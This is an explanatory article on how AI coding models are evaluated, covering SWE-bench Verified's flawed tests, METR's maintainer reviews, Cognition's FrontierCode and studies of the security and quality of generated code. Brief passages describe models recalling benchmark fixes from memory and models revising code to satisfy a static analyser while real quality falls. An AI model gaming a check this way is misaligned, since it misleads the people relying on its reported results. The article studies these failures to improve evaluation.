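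The models did better on files than on functions. The two sets contain different tasks, but Yang and colleagues also compared the same 1,891 functions in both settings. GPT-5.4 got 50.1% of them right when it wrote each one separately and 55.0% when it wrote the whole file. Writing the neighbouring functions seems to have provided useful context about what each one had to do.

Whole projects were much harder, though the strict scoring exaggerates the drop. Of the 58 projects Claude Code wrote from a description alone, 74.1% built, and those passed 91.0% of their tests on average, but only 13 passed every test. A larger program has more places to go wrong. A model that gets each part right 95% of the time would get all ten parts of a program right only about 60% of the time. Many of the failed projects may have needed only small repairs.

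The best function-level result was 45.2% in Python, the language of HumanEval, MBPP and APPS, compared with 65.4% in Java, 72.2% in Go, 77.3% in JavaScript and 78.5% in C++. The Python result shows that models can be very good at Python exercises and still have trouble with code in Python projects. Python isn't necessarily the hardest language, because the projects differ from language to language.

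Some of the failures may be unfair. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the task descriptions after reading the original code, and wrote extra tests for projects whose own tests checked too little of the code. If a description left out a detail that the tests required, a reasonable program would fail. Three models reviewed every description, and people revised the ones with low ratings, but one of the reviewers was Claude Sonnet 4.6.

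### Larger tasks, graded by the same kind of tests

SWE-bench Verified was for years the best-known benchmark of work on existing code. Its 500 issues come from 12 Python projects. An agent gets the issue and the code from before the fix. The agent's change must pass two sets of hidden tests, one that fails until the issue is fixed and one that checks that everything else still works. Epoch AI, a research group, called this set-up realistic and estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed.

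OpenAI, which had helped create SWE-bench Verified, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Those 82 tasks make up 16% of the whole benchmark, well above Epoch AI's estimate, and the 362 tasks outside the audit may have faults too.

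In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task was to make a diagram tool take account of Python type hints. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so any solution that chose another name fails. MBPP solutions also fail if a function has the wrong name, but there the model can read the right name in the asserts. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for behaviour missing from the description. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

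By September 2026, the leading system had scored 97% on SWE-bench Verified, according to Kadam. It failed only 15 tasks, so it must have solved at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI judged extremely difficult or impossible. Some of these tasks may have been easier than the reviewers thought, but OpenAI also found that models from three companies could reproduce parts of the benchmark from memory, including exact fixes. On one task, the tests required a parameter that the issue did not clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

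OpenAI recommended replacing it with SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks from more projects. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that about 30% of these tasks were broken as well and withdrew the recommendation. Some had tests that were too strict, and others had tests that an incomplete fix could pass.

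Larger tasks cover more of what programmers do, but they are harder to grade. In HumanEval, the same person writes a task's description and tests together. In these larger benchmarks, the tests were meant to check a particular change that programmers had discussed among themselves. OpenAI points out that such tests often don't match the written issue closely enough to grade someone who wasn't part of the discussion.

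### What maintainers would accept

Even fair tests cover only part of what a project expects. Maintainers, who decide which changes to merge into the main code, also look at how a change is written. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 changes written by AI agents, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

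The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers, without knowing who had written which. All 47 had originally been merged, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so that a rate of 34% became 50%. This adjustment narrowed the gap between the models' test score and their merge rate from 35 percentage points to about 24. Even after the adjustment, about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

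The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style, which tests can't measure. They rejected others because the changes broke something else or didn't fix the issue, and these rejections point to weak tests. The 68% is based on only 47 changes, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's margins don't account for this uncertainty. But the models' merge rate would stay well below their test score anywhere in that range.

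METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. A human programmer can revise a change after a reviewer comments on it, but the agents had only one attempt. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, though they might normally have rejected a change for lacking them. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the gap may differ for current models.

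Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark to measure whether maintainers would merge a model's code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote tasks and grading criteria for their own code, spending more than 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are ordinary tests. Others check that the change leaves unrelated files alone, or have a language model judge whether the code follows the project's conventions. A solution scores zero if it fails any criterion that a maintainer would treat as a reason not to merge it. Otherwise it gets a weighted share of the points.

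FrontierCode also handles cases like `get_annotation` by having a language model adapt the tests to the names the agent chose before the harness runs them. Another check runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they have to fail. If they pass, they don't detect the problem the agent was supposed to fix.

One task shows how strict the criteria can be. The agent has to write a helper, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning a C++ program prints. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error output. The user would see the same text, so a test of the program's behaviour would pass. But if someone later changed the helper to write to a file, only the first line of these warnings would go there. The maintainer counted this as a reason to reject the change. Other maintainers might have accepted it and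 asked for a small correction.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and more criteria for thoroughness, meaning things that an agent should work out from the request and the code without being told. For example, if a user reports a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a similar piece of code, the agent should fix both. This is much closer to understanding human intent than anything in APPS. Eight models scored as follows:

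| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

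The scores are averages of points, so a score of 45.5% doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of Claude Opus 5.5's changes. Since no change can earn more than full points, at least 45.5% of the changes must have no serious fault.

SWE-2, Cognition's own model, dropped from third place to sixth. Its lead over Kimi K3, the model Cognition built it from, stayed at about six points, which is some evidence against Cognition having tuned it to the older version of the benchmark. The tasks in FrontierCode are private, so outsiders can't check whether the criteria are fair. This matters more for FrontierCode than for HumanEval, because FrontierCode's criteria depend on taste and the company that runs it also sells a coding agent.

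### Security, speed and readability

Kadam's *Beyond Passing Tests* reviews 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code and collects earlier measurements of its quality. Some of the clearest results concern security. In BaxBench, a benchmark of server programs, researchers successfully attacked around half of each model's programs that had passed the functional tests. In Kadam's own experiments, leading agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks in SusVibes, a benchmark built from real projects.

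In one study, GPT-4's programs for a set of interview problems took on average 3.12 times as long to run as human solutions. Another study found style or maintainability problems in 1,930 of 4,066 programs by ChatGPT. In a third, agents that repeatedly extended their own programs wrote code 2.3 times as verbose as that in 473 open-source projects.

Kadam also tested thirteen current models. The more capable ones wrote code that was more secure and easier to maintain, but no more efficient. Passing more tests may therefore be a weak sign that a model writes more secure and maintainable code, but many programs that work are still insecure.

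Adding an automatic measure of quality doesn't fully solve the problem, because models can learn to satisfy the measure. In one technique Kadam tested, the model revises its program until a static analyser, a tool that looks for faults in code without running it, reports fewer problems. Reported problems fell, but a second language model rated the code lower for every model tested. Most studies would miss this kind of side effect, since only 70 of the 628 measured any aspect of quality other than the one they set out to improve.

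### The case for tests

Unlike human and model judges, tests cost little to run, can be rerun by anyone with the files, and apply the same standard to every program. The maintainers in METR's study, for example, rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had already merged. Merged code isn't always right either. For 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change that the project had accepted, and one audit found a security hole in a project's published code. Model judges have other weaknesses, such as a bias toward longer answers.

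Test-based benchmarks have also tracked real progress. While HumanEval scores climbed between 2021 and 2025, models went from completing single functions to fixing issues in large projects. OpenAI says SWE-bench Verified gave a strong signal of progress in its first years, and METR says its results don't make benchmarks useless for comparing models.

Results from tests and from stricter grading can also agree. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) lists seven models' scores on several benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2.1 uses tests to grade work in a command line, while FrontierCode 1.1 uses the maintainers' criteria. The models rank in a similar order on both, with a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 would mean the same order. Seven models are too few for a precise figure, and the weakest came last on both, which raises the correlation.

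The evidence for short functions is more mixed. In PolyCodeEval, GPT-5.4 alone wrote 8.4 percentage points more correct functions than Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone, a clear lead on 2,324 tasks. On whole files, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was ahead by three tasks out of 150. When each model worked in its own company's agent, GPT-5.4 led by 20 percentage points on files, partly because Claude Code produced no gradable output on 20 tasks. On projects, Claude Sonnet 4.6 led by one out of 58. Two models are too few to establish a correlation, but these results show that the agent software can matter more than the difference in function-level scores.

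A benchmark predicts even less about harder work when most models score highly on it. SWE-2 had the best score of the seven models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 92.8% to GPT-6 Astra's 89.9%, but on the harder Terminal-Bench 4 it solved 27.3% of the tasks to GPT-6 Astra's 57.9%.
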